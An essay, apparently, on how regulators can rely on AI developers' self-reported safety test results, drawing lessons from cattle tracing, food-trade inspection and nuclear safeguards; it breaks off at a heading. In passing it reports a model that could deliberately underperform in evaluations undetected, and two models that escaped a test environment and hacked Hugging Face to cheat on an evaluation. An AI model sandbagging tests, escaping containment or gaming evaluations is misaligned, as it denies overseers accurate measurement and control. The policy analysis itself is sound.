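# Self-reported AI safety test results and the regulator's right to inspect them

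## How self-reporting and inspection fit together

A safety evaluation, or safety test, is a structured test of whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. The tester gives the model a set of tasks, such as planning the production of a pathogen or breaking into a computer, scores its attempts and compares the scores with a threshold. The developer then decides whether to release the model, add safeguards first, or withhold it. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models run most of these tests on their own products, and governments learn the results from them. A self-report is a company's statement of test results for its own product. An inspection right is a regulator's legal power to see records, premises, staff or the product itself, whether or not the company agrees.

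In cattle keeping and the food trade, businesses keep their own records and officials may check them. This combination of self-reporting and inspection is new in AI. The AI laws apply to frontier developers. In California, New York and Illinois, these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, for most duties, take in more than $500 million a year. The EU sets its computing threshold at 10²⁵ operations, but its AI Office, which supervises such models, can exempt models above the threshold and include models below it.

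### A cyberattack test and a release decision

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyberattack capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's safety framework sets out how the company tests its models and what it does when a test shows danger. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI had rated earlier models no higher than High, the level below Critical.

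OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, describes the tests that led OpenAI to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included the answers, so it built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra got its own code to run on these far more often than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two unreported flaws. Human experts then tested it against a hardened browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox, and on the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

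Crossing the threshold meant that OpenAI could release Astra only after adding stronger safeguards, and it delayed parts of the development and release while it built them. In OpenAI's tests with requests designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September with a short summary, *Safety overview* (2026), and a longer "system card", the industry's usual name for a model report, in which a developer sets out the tests, results and safeguards for one model.

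Outside specialists helped to attack the safeguards, but OpenAI itself chose the tasks, ran them, judged one set unreliable, wrote the threshold, and concluded that the model had crossed it and that the new safeguards were enough. It also noted that the cyberattack scores came from a special access programme for defenders, not from the settings most users get. Without that detail, a reader could easily misread the scores. The test record consists of the model version, the test questions, the settings, the full transcripts and the scores, and a published percentage is a very small part of it.

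Astra's result is easier to believe than a reassuring one because it was unwelcome to the company that reported it. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to make a novel chemical or biological weapon, and concluded that it could not. MCNAIR, an outside group, reviewed that decision using only public evidence. It noted that the assessment depended heavily on labour-intensive tests with human participants or experts. The latest automated test that it knew of for this threshold had first appeared in May 2026, with an earlier model. None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong, but the same score could come from a model that poses no such danger or from a test too weak to reveal it.

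### Why regulators depend on developers' results

Outside organisations also test these models, but in each case below the developer had to give them access. Anthropic reported that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had reached findings consistent with the company's own assessment of Mythos 5.1 and its sister model Fable 5.1. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the companies that have submitted models to the US Commerce Department's testing centre.

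A thorough test may require more access than the public version of a model allows, and the developer already has that access. METR's comparison of the frontier AI laws lists what evaluators may need under the EU's Code of Practice, which explains how companies can comply with the EU's AI Act. As far as security allows, this includes the model's internal states, its written reasoning, and versions with most of the refusals removed. Evaluators also need computing power, engineers and staff, which cost money. The developer already has these because it needed them to build the model.

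Regulators find expertise harder to get than money. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, some of them employees of the developer Google DeepMind, argue that a government body receiving safety information needs four things: the ability to keep secrets, the technical competence to understand the reports, the resources and legal authority to act on them, and independence. They expect governments to need significant time and talent to acquire these. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not deal with general-purpose models at all, which they cite as a sign of how far behind regulators can fall.

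Outside testers also have less time than developers, who can test throughout training. The Code of Practice recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days of access before release. A US order of June 2026 allows for up to 30 days of voluntary government access. According to CIO Dive, an earlier version allowed for up to 90, which technology executives and some presidential advisers thought too long. An agency that has the model for a month must choose a few questions, and it will probably look at the developer's own results when choosing them.

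Kolt and colleagues conclude that governments should routinely get information from developers. They point to aviation regulators, who may conduct sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators, who have privileged access to new products. They also expect reporting to improve conduct, because a company that must report its safety tests, and whose claims outsiders can verify, has less reason to skimp on testing. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on verification. If nobody can check the reports, a careless company has a reason to polish them but rather little reason to test carefully. The aviation example also concerns inspection more than reporting.

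### From promises to statutes

In July 2023, the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* announced that companies had agreed, among other things, to report publicly what their systems could and could not do. That October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) made part of this mandatory. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of models above 10²⁶ operations to report the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The order covered "information, reports, or records", so at least on paper it applied to the underlying material as well as the summary. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Binding law has since come from the EU and US states. The EU's AI Act has bound developers of these models since 2 August 2025,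 and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the Illinois rules on safety frameworks and audits do not apply until 1 January 2028.

### Approval, state testing and voluntary disclosure

Mandatory self-reporting is easy to confuse with three other arrangements, and American policy in 2026 supplies an example of each.

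Under state approval, a company may not release a product until an authority agrees, as with a licence. Some US officials talked of an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press noted that the June 2026 order explicitly forbids this. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the framework cannot be read as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would grant the power to require such approval. By 4 December, Congress had still not reached a clear consensus on what a federal law should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

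In government testing, officials run the tests themselves. The June order set up a classified process for measuring models' cyberattack abilities, and it lets developers give the government early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the standards are confidential and that neither side has to publish the findings or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive said that the company had submitted Astra. The government may learn a good deal from such a test, but other regulators, including the states with reporting laws, learn nothing from it unless someone passes the result on.

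With voluntary disclosure, a company decides what to reveal and can stop when it likes. On 29 September 2026 the heads of six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding, but a signatory could drop its auditor without breaking the law.

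Under mandatory self-reporting, the company tests its own AI and decides whether to release it, but must report the test results. California chose this approach after its governor vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the successor bill "very light-touch". In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey makes a reasonable case that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The drawback is that the regulator's evidence comes from the party with the most to lose from it.

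### Six conditions for relying on a self-report

Whether that price is acceptable depends on what surrounds the report. A regulator who did not run a test has good grounds to rely on the developer's account of it if:

1. the report is correct and complete;
2. the records behind it survive;
3. the regulator may see those records;
4. misreporting costs the developer more than it gains;
5. whoever checks the report is independent of the developer;
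6. checking can show whether the result was right.

The regulator wants reports to be correct and complete, and the other items on the list are there because nobody can confirm either from the report alone. A report is correct if what it states is true, and complete if it includes everything the developer had to report. A correct report can easily be incomplete. Suppose the law had required OpenAI to report all its cyberattack tests on Astra, and OpenAI had sent in only the ExploitBench score. The report would have been correct, but the regulator would have missed the doubts about contamination, the second test and the two unreported flaws.

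Finding such a gap requires checking the report against the underlying records. Those records must exist and the regulator must have the right to see them, and a legal system can easily provide for one without the other. A company may lawfully delete its transcripts before anyone asks for them, or it may keep them all and show none. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, quotes the researcher Alex Engler as saying that many federal agencies lacked the authority to make companies retain data, code, models and documentation, the authority to subpoena those materials, and the technical ability to audit the systems. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers hand over the underlying code and data along with the results, which would make such gaps quicker to find.

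The condition about cost is partly arithmetic. If a false report is worth *g* to a developer, the chance of discovery is *p* and the penalty is *F*, then lying does not pay so long as *p* × *F* is greater than *g*. With one chance in twenty of discovery, the penalty has to exceed twenty times the gain. The chance of discovery falls if the records are gone, if the regulator is not allowed to see them, or if the person checking would rather not find anything. The conditions therefore depend on one another, and a large statutory fine deters little where the others fail badly. Each condition can also be met to a greater or lesser degree, and strength in one can make up for some weakness in another. For example, a whistleblower may expose a false report whose records are gone, and a regulator who can retest the model has less need of old transcripts.

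Independence matters because a checker who depends on the developer for future work has a reason to be lenient. But independence does not ensure that the checker examines the right question. For the annual audit that Illinois will require, METR reads the statute as saying that an outside auditor must establish whether the company followed its safety framework and published its reports, but does not have to establish whether the model is safe. An honest and independent auditor could therefore approve a company whose central test result was mistaken.

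The last condition is probably the hardest to meet for AI. An official who doubts a farmer's herd register can count the cattle. A perfect record of Astra's 100% on ExploitBench would have confirmed the score, but it took a new test to find out whether the model was skilled or had seen the answers. Low scores raise a worse problem. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it found that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. These were adversarial tests, and the company reports that in its alignment tests Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions. But if a model did underperform deliberately in a real evaluation, the developer could report the low score in good faith and keep every transcript, and an inspector who read them all might still reach the wrong conclusion.

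## Traceability in livestock and food

Traceability is the ability to follow an animal or product through its owners and locations using records. An official can count a farmer's cattle, but the count means little without a record to compare it with. Cattle owners write most of these records themselves, and Britain publishes figures on how often inspectors find them wrong.

*Traceability*, a chapter of meat-industry guidance from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), describes the general design of a livestock tracing system. Every animal has an identity number. Whoever receives the animal records the number and the date, and does so again when it leaves, so an auditor can later trace it from the farm where it was born through an auction and a fattening farm to an abattoir. A central authority issues the numbers, collects the reports and sends inspectors. FAO suggests splitting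 these jobs between several bodies so that they check one another to some extent.

Britain built its central cattle database, the Cattle Tracing System, in response to disease. It dates from 1998, towards the end of the epidemic of BSE, or "mad cow disease". Defra's *Changes to bovine identification, registration, and movement in England* (2023), a consultation by the UK's food and farming ministry, uses the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001 to explain why tracing matters. More than 6 million cattle and sheep were culled in that outbreak, which cost the economy an estimated £8 billion. Tracing helps vets find the animals that an infected one has had contact with, and the sooner they find them, the fewer they have to kill. It does not prevent epidemics, since the cattle database was already three years old at the time of the 2001 outbreak.

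### The records of one cow

A new keeper first registers the holding, the place where the animals will live, and then obtains a herd mark, a code for the herd. According to Highland Council's *Registering and transporting animals*, a keeper needs the herd mark to buy ear tags, and must also tell the British Cattle Movement Service, which runs the database. The Welsh Government tells keepers to order no more tags than they will use in a year and to store unused ones securely. A keeper with many spare tags could register calves that do not exist or replace one animal with another.

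When a calf is born, the keeper tags it, enters it in the holding register (the farm's own list of its cattle) and registers the birth with the Service. *What to do after a calf is born*, the official guidance for England and Wales, explains that the keeper then receives a passport, which records the animal's movements until its death. Welsh Government's *Sustainable Farming Scheme* gives keepers 36 hours to put the first tag in a dairy calf, 20 days for the second, and 27 days to apply for the passport. In England, a calf whose keeper misses the 27-day deadline may get no passport. Without one, it cannot enter the food chain and can leave the farm only for disposal, so the keeper loses nearly all its value. The rule is harsh, but the system depends most on the keeper's word when a calf is born, because often nobody else knows it exists.

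Later events usually involve a second person. *Report and record cattle movements*, the guidance on buying, selling and moving animals, requires a keeper to write the date of each arrival or departure in the holding register and the passport, and to report it to the Service within three days. The seller and the buyer each do this, so one sale should leave entries in two farm registers, a passport and the national database. Farms must keep their registers for ten years, and markets and abattoirs for three.

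Because so many entries describe the same event, the Service can often spot a missing one. The British Cattle Movement Service's *Inferred Movements* gives the example of an animal reported leaving Holding A on 1 June and Holding B on 1 September, with no report of its arrival at Holding B. The Service assumes that it arrived on 1 June and asks the keeper to check the farm's records and confirm or correct the date. The method relies on a cow being in only one place at a time, so it cannot detect missing reports when the remaining ones are consistent. If neither keeper had reported the animal's move from Holding A to Holding B and back, the database would show that it had never left Holding A.

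British vets routinely use these records against bovine tuberculosis. When a herd loses its disease-free status, they look for animals that recently left it and for herds that may have infected it. Defra's *Annual Report for 2023 on Official Controls performed in Great Britain* reports that these searches led to 5,521 separate skin tests and that officials began 98% of the searches within the 13-day target. The 98% figure does not show how many of the animals officials found.

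### What inspectors find on farms

Officials in England and Wales must check at least 3% of cattle holdings a year. *Cattle identification visits*, the government's guidance, explains that they choose a fifth of these holdings at random and the rest by risk, mostly farms where they have found problems before. The visit takes place within 48 hours of the first contact. The keeper must gather the cattle and show the officer every document requested. The officer compares the animals with their ear tags, their passports and the holding register, and checks how the keeper stores unused tags. Two days may be enough to tidy a register, but it is much harder to produce the right number of correctly tagged cattle in that time.

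In 2023, inspectors visited 2,198 of Great Britain's 65,730 cattle holdings, or 3.34%, and found breaches at 1,295 of them, or 59%. They examined 264,172 animals and found something wrong with 27,646, or about 10%. The rate for holdings is so much higher than the rate for animals because one late report is enough to count a whole holding as in breach.

Neither percentage is a national error rate, because the published totals combine randomly chosen farms with the 80% of inspected farms that a computerised risk analysis picked, using signs such as earlier breaches and unusually large purchases of replacement tags. The share of farms with breaches rose from 45% in 2022 to 59% in 2023. Defra's annual report suggests that changes to the selection criteria or better intelligence might explain this. If so, inspectors had become better at finding careless farms, and cattle keepers as a whole may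 have been no more careless than before.

Records of tag purchases are a useful clue because they come from outside the farm. A keeper who buys many replacements may have cattle that keep losing their tags, or may be giving old identities to new animals. Officials can check the records before deciding whether to inspect the farm.

A 3.34% inspection rate means an average of one visit per farm every 30 years, or about one every 150 years counting only random visits, so a farm that gives no cause for suspicion is rarely visited. The system would be very weak if inspections were its only check. They matter more for estimating how reliable the rest of the records are, and a separate result for the random fifth of inspections would be more useful for this than the combined figure.

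Most of the breaches concern late or missing reports from keepers. In 2023 this was the problem at 751 of the 1,295 farms and for about half of the animals with errors, most of which had only one error. Farmers Weekly's *Top livestock cross-compliance breaches and how to avoid them* shows a similar pattern over ten years of British cattle inspections. Failure to report a movement made up 35% of the main breaches. Another 22% concerned dead animals, for example where the keeper still had the passport or had never reported the death. An unreturned passport could allow a living animal to be passed off as the dead one.

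In Ireland, too, more than half of the cattle farms inspected in one year broke at least one rule. According to Irish Farmers Journal's *Over half of farmers inspected breach cattle tagging rules*, 2,255 of 3,607 failed, and 717 of those received a financial penalty. A tracing system can evidently keep working despite many small errors, provided that most of them delay a search rather than send it to the wrong farm.

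A Scottish case shows how officials can repair such errors. In March 2024 inspectors visited the Scottish Government's own bull stud farm at Knocknagael, their only cattle identification inspection there since 2020. According to the Scottish Government's *Cattle Identification Inspection (CII) statistics* (2025), the farm had failed to notify the national database properly of 31 movements and seven deaths, and five animals had lost a tag. But the farm had recorded all the movements correctly in its own register, which officials used to correct the database. If the register had been as incomplete as the database, officials would have had to ask every farm that had sent animals to Knocknagael or received them from it.

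### Penalties and second chances

The first penalty is a ban on moving animals, which officers can impose without going to court. If the discrepancies affect less than 20% of the herd or its records, the officer may restrict the animals concerned. Above 20%, the restriction covers the whole herd until at least 80% of it meets the rules. Obstructing the visit also leads to a whole-herd restriction, so a keeper gains nothing by turning the officer away. In 2023 inspectors imposed whole-herd restrictions on 89 British farms, about 4% of those they visited. Agriland's *455 herds restricted for tag, registration and movement breaches* reports that Irish officials restricted 455 herds for serious breaches in 2024 and later lifted 256 of the notices after working with the farmers to correct the problems.

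The law is strictest about animals that cannot be identified. The keeper, who should have kept the record, has to prove what the animal is and where it came from. If the keeper cannot, officials may order its slaughter without compensation and charge the keeper for the cost. Courts can also impose fines of up to £5,000 per animal and, in the worst cases, prison sentences.

England plans to deal more gently with ordinary mistakes. Under a process that Defra proposed in 2023, an official who finds a problem first sends an improvement notice, which explains the error and how to correct it. A keeper who does not correct it in time gets a stop notice, with further guidance. The case goes to the local authority, which considers prosecution, only after both notices. Clear fraud, such as deliberately giving an animal a false identity, goes straight to stronger action. According to Defra's *Summary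 of responses and government response* (2025), 73% of respondents to the online consultation supported the plan, and the government intends to adopt it.

The case for leniency is that the government wants accurate data more than fines, and a keeper who expects punishment for a late report may not send it. Some respondents made this point about the government's plan to let keepers register a calf late for a fee if they can establish its identity, warning that too high a fee would encourage dishonesty. Others thought that the fee had to deter people, or keepers would abuse the arrangement. Both worries seem fair. Two free corrections will probably bring in more late reports, but they also mean that a keeper who reports nothing until an inspector visits may pay no penalty. The plan therefore depends on officials being able to tell forgetfulness from fraud, which is easier when somebody else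 has a record of the same event.

### The other party's record

In 2017, vets found *Mycoplasma bovis*, a bacterial disease of cattle, in New Zealand for the first time. NAIT, the country's tracing scheme for cattle and deer, gave investigators more than a thousand reports on the movements, histories and locations of animals. But an article in New Zealand's Farmers Weekly, written from the scheme's side and drawing on an official review of NAIT, acknowledged that the scheme had no second set of data with which to verify a recorded movement. Officials could confirm a movement only by inspecting the farm, which the article called extremely costly.

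The review proposed linking the database to the Animal Status Declaration, a form that New Zealand farmers already fill in when they send animals away. Farmers had used it mainly to state the animals' health status, such as whether they came from a herd with tuberculosis. The article added that a form in triplicate, with a unique number, would give the farmer, the transporter and the receiver a copy each. An official could then compare the forms with the database from a desk and visit only the farms where the two did not match. The forms would also cover sheep and pigs, which NAIT did not.

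Other countries have had to decide how many people should report the same journey. In Lowe, in *Traceability Systems In Other Pork Export Markets*, a comparison for the American pork industry, the answer varies:

| Country | Who reports a movement of pigs | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Sender and receiver, separately | 7 days each |
| Brazil | Sender and receiver, separately | Sender before the journey, receiver within 30 days |
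| Denmark | Sender or receiver, depending on the type of movement | 7 days |
| Australia | Sender, carrier and receiver each complete part of one record | Receiver submits it within 48 hours |

Lowe notes that two separate reports are more work but easier to audit, because it is unlikely that both parties would fail to report. Two reports help only if somebody compares them, however, and Lowe found no document describing such an audit in Canada or Brazil. A buyer and a seller usually have different interests, since the buyer wants proof of what arrived and the seller wants proof that it left. Two reports help much less when the sender and receiver are the same company, or when both gain from hiding the movement.

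Reporting delays are another problem. FAO notes that some animals are always "floating", meaning they have moved but the central register does not yet show it. Brazil gives receivers up to 30 days to report, so a contagious disease could spread far before both reports were in. FAO recommends that farmers record each movement in their own registers immediately, so that investigators can consult those in the meantime.

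England plans to replace the Cattle Tracing System in 2027. It also plans to abolish the duty to keep a separate holding register, from a date still to be set, because keepers now write much of the same information twice. Livestock Information Service's *Recording Livestock Movements in England*, the technical guide to the new service, provides for one entry per movement, which names the origin and destination and which the receiving party must confirm.

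Defra expects the new database to end mismatches between farm and government records. It will save work, and naming the destination will speed up a search. But officials also use mismatches to find errors. At Knocknagael, they compared the database with the farm's register and found 31 movements that the farm had not reported properly. With only one record, they could not make that comparison. The receiver's confirmation keeps part of the check, although a busy farmer may check somebody else's entry less carefully than his own. In the consultation, 17% of respondents said they would still keep their own records.

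The present system also has to change for practical reasons. FarmingUK's *New cattle reporting system clears key hurdle ahead of 2027 rollout* reported in October 2026 that government assessors had found that some of the old livestock databases had difficulty handling demand and were becoming prone to failure. The replacement programme had received a red rating, the warning level for delivery, in March.

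The British Meat Processors Association (2026) wrote to the environment secretary that separate databases in the devolved administrations were undermining tracing across Great Britain. According to the technical guide for the English service, the process for reporting a movement to Scotland or Wales is still under review. A buyer's record is of little use in checking the seller's if the two are in databases that nobody can search together.

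### Why farmers have resisted

Canada has good reason to want more reports from cattle farmers. Its rules require a tag before an animal leaves the farm where it was born and a report when it is slaughtered, but the system does not record where it goes in between. During an outbreak, officials have to contact one site after another and wait for records while the disease spreads. The Canadian Food Inspection Agency's *Proposed federal livestock traceability requirements* would close most of this gap. A farm that received cattle would have seven days to report the tag numbers, the dates, the site they came from and the trailer's number plate. The transporter would supply some of these details and keep them for two years, so investigators would have a record from someone other than the farmer.

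The proposal includes many concessions. Farmers would not have to report births or deaths, movements within one farm, or movements to grazing land where their cattle do not mix with others. Auctions could report the number of animals that arrived without listing their tag numbers. The agency has still not finalised the rules and says it is hearing and considering concerns. Privacy seems to be one of them, since the agency stresses on its page that normally only the account holder and officials enforcing animal health law can see the data.

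After BSE was discovered in the United States in late 2003, the Department of Agriculture announced a national scheme meant to trace any animal within 48 hours. According to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Animal Identification & Tracing*, parts of the industry and the public disliked the scheme, and the department dropped it in 2010. A narrower 2013 rule covers only livestock that cross state lines. Since November 2024, new official ear tags for cattle under that rule have had to be electronically readable, and some producers object to the cost and to what they regard as federal overreach.

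Farmers also worry about who else might see the records. The states hold much of the data, and their freedom-of-information laws differ in how far they protect it. A party to a lawsuit could also ask a court to order its release. Tracing can bring liability too, because a buyer who once could not tell which farm had mistreated an animal may now be able to prove it. Producers were always responsible for the animals they sold, as the National Agricultural Law Center points out, but that responsibility matters more when someone can trace a problem back to them. Any regulator that depends on self-reports faces this difficulty, because the evidence may later be used against the people who must supply it.

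### From the carcass to the shop

Ear tags identify animals only until slaughter, after which the abattoir needs a new set of records. FAO recommends giving each carcass a number immediately after skinning and linking it to the animal's identity number. Some abattoirs rely on time instead. If they know how long meat takes to get from slaughter to packaging, they can use the time on the packet to trace the meat to a consignment of animals. Once workers bone the meat and mix it, the abattoir can't trace it to a single cow and can at best list all the carcasses that went into the batch.

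Beyond the abattoir, food law mostly relies on "one step back, one step forward": each business must know who supplied it and which businesses it supplied. The Food Standards Agency's *Manual for Official Controls*, which guides British meat inspectors, cites the source of this duty, Article 18 of the EU's Regulation 178/2002. No business has to know the whole route. An investigator starts at the shop and works back, asking each business who supplied it.

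This costs the businesses little, but one firm without usable records can stop the search. Suppose that nine firms in ten keep usable records, and that failures are independent. An investigator who needs records from five firms will then succeed with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If only seven in ten keep usable records, the figure drops to 17%. Cattle tracing avoids much of this problem because the reports are already in one database when the search begins.

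The US food traceability rule requires firms that handle certain higher-risk foods, including leafy greens and soft cheeses, to record specified details when they pack, ship, receive or transform the food. They must also attach a lot code that stays with the product as it changes hands. If the Food and Drug Administration asks for the records, the firm generally has 24 hours to produce them. The agency originally set the compliance date for January 2026, and in 2025 it proposed a postponement to July 2028.

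Officials also inspect the food trade less than the law suggests. English local authorities carry out "food standards" checks, which cover matters such as whether food is what its label says. Between October 2023 and March 2024, they completed 83% of the checks due at the highest-risk businesses and only 12% of those due at the two lower-risk groups. Some said they lacked the staff. In the meat trade, officials did not visit any of Britain's 29 controlled hide establishments in 2023, again because of pressure on resources. Inspectors had the legal right to visit all these places, but a business that knew how rarely they came would have had little reason to worry about an inspection.

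### When tests contradict the paperwork

Traceability records can agree and still be false. In January 2013, Irish authorities announced that DNA tests had found horse in burgers sold as beef, and tests elsewhere in Europe soon found it in other products. The buyers had paperwork for beef. Each could name a supplier, as the law required, and the supplier's invoices would have matched. Comparing the two firms' invoices would only have confirmed that they had traded something described as beef.

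The DNA test succeeded because it did not depend on anybody's account of the meat. But it could not identify the firm that had made the switch, so investigators had to go back through the traders' records to find where the paperwork changed from horse to beef. The scandal is also one reason for better records of the horses themselves. Horse & Hound's *Every horse's location to be registered as part of new UK-EU agreement* reported in November 2026 that British owners will have to record where their horses normally live, under an agreement that takes effect in March 2028. The magazine warns that without effective enforcement, only diligent owners will comply.

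Claims about how a farmer raised an animal are harder to check than claims about its species. Lowe distinguishes between tracing where a product has been and tracing an attribute, such as "no antibiotics ever". The buyer has no independent record of an attribute. The buyer of a steer knows when it arrived, but has only the seller's word for what was in its feed. The next buyer relies on the same word, so a false statement can pass unchanged through a perfectly kept chain of records, as it did with the Peanut Corporation of America's safety certificates.

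When US officials tested cattle sold as raised without antibiotics, they found antibiotic residues in some. A positive result is strong evidence against the claim, but it doesn't show whether the farmer lied, made a mistake or bought contaminated feed. A negative result is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because an animal's body clears most drugs in time. If a farmer treats a calf with antibiotics and waits some weeks before sending it to slaughter, a test may find no residue even though the label is false.

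Horse DNA remains in the meat, so a second laboratory can settle a dispute by testing the same burger. AI safety tests can't always be checked this way. Antibiotic residues disappear, and after that only the farm's medicine records, or the vet who sold the drugs, can show what happened. Britain's residue testing uses evidence from both the meat and the farm. When a sample from a slaughtered animal contains too much of a drug, officials trace it to the farm and investigate the cause there. They can do this only if the animal was given a numbered ear tag and reported as a calf, months or years earlier.

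## Correct reports and complete reports

Checking that a report is correct is easier than checking that it is complete. An inspector can look for every animal on a farmer's herd register, but the register doesn't help them find a cow it leaves out. They could still see that cow in a field, whereas a safety test that a developer ran and did not report may exist only as files on the developer's own computers.

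### Iraq's undeclared programme

Nuclear inspectors learned the difference in Iraq. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check the declaration much as an accountant checks a stockroom. For each site they calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

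and ask whether the answer is further from zero than measurement error can explain. If it is, somebody has diverted material or the figures are wrong. This is a good test of correctness. But uranium that never entered the books changes none of the four terms, so a country can pass the test with a secret stockpile next door.

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and for years inspectors visited its declared sites and accounted for the material there. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave them much wider access, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Part of it was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad that inspectors had been visiting regularly.

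From then on, the IAEA had to look for undeclared material as well as check what countries declared. Under the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that it introduced in 1997, countries also report on activities such as uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors may visit more places and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear work. For countries without the protocol, the agency concludes each year at most that the *declared* material stayed in peaceful use. It draws that conclusion about *all* the material only for countries that have the protocol, and only after a broader evaluation.

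Inspectors can sometimes tell from physical evidence that a report is incomplete. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams, but the IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several separations over a period of years. An unreported AI test leaves no similar physical trace. An outsider might hear of it from an employee or a contractor, but only by luck.

### What developers have to report

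California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new model or a substantially modified one. Developers below the revenue threshold need to give only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages and the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took to follow their safety framework. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

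Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a regular summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This matters because a company may use a model for months before selling it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal copies often have fewer safeguards than the public version and much more access, for instance to the company's code and servers.

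The EU's Code of Practice requires much more from developers that sign it. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the AI Act, each developer gives the AI Office a Model Report, in which it must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. For each relevant test, the developer describes the tasks, the scoring and the methods it used to bring out the model's abilities. It also compares the scores with human performance, where that applies, and with the scores of other versions of the model.

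| | California transparency report | California internal-use summary | EU Model Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader | The public | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office |
| Timing | By release | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | By release, then usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Test results | Summary | Summary | All results relevant to understanding the risks |
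| Samples of the model's output | None required | None required | At least five random samples per relevant test, and more on request |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | No specific provision | Only where national security law requires them |

### What the developer decides

In California the developer chooses the tests, sets the thresholds, and decides how much detail a summary needs and when a model has changed enough to require a new public report. Kwon and Casper give the example of an internal system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, but if the company considers each adjustment immaterial, it does not have to disclose anything until the next quarterly summary. They also note that SB 53 requires a review before a company uses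 a model "extensively" internally but does not define "extensively".

A developer that redacts a published report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Tests left out of a summary are probably a bigger problem than redactions, because readers can see that a paragraph has been blacked out but have no sign that a test was never mentioned.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach. Like Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, they consider a transparency law a sensible first step, mainly because it produces evidence for later laws. They count the level of detail in the safety frameworks among the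 choices California still has to make as it implements the law.

The EU leaves less to the developer, but the developer still judges which results are relevant and draws the random samples. It also judges whether it has reasonable grounds to think that its safety justification no longer holds, in which case it must update the report. It may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim one and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The public sees less than the AI Office. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they remove sensitive commercial information from it. Because the duty to file a Model Report arises when a model goes on the market, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to learn little about the abilities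 of models that stay inside the company.

A report can also meet every legal requirement and still omit what a regulator would most like to know. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that the models were apparently looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI has since asked California to require companies to monitor for such incidents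 while training and testing their models.

### The lowest of ten runs

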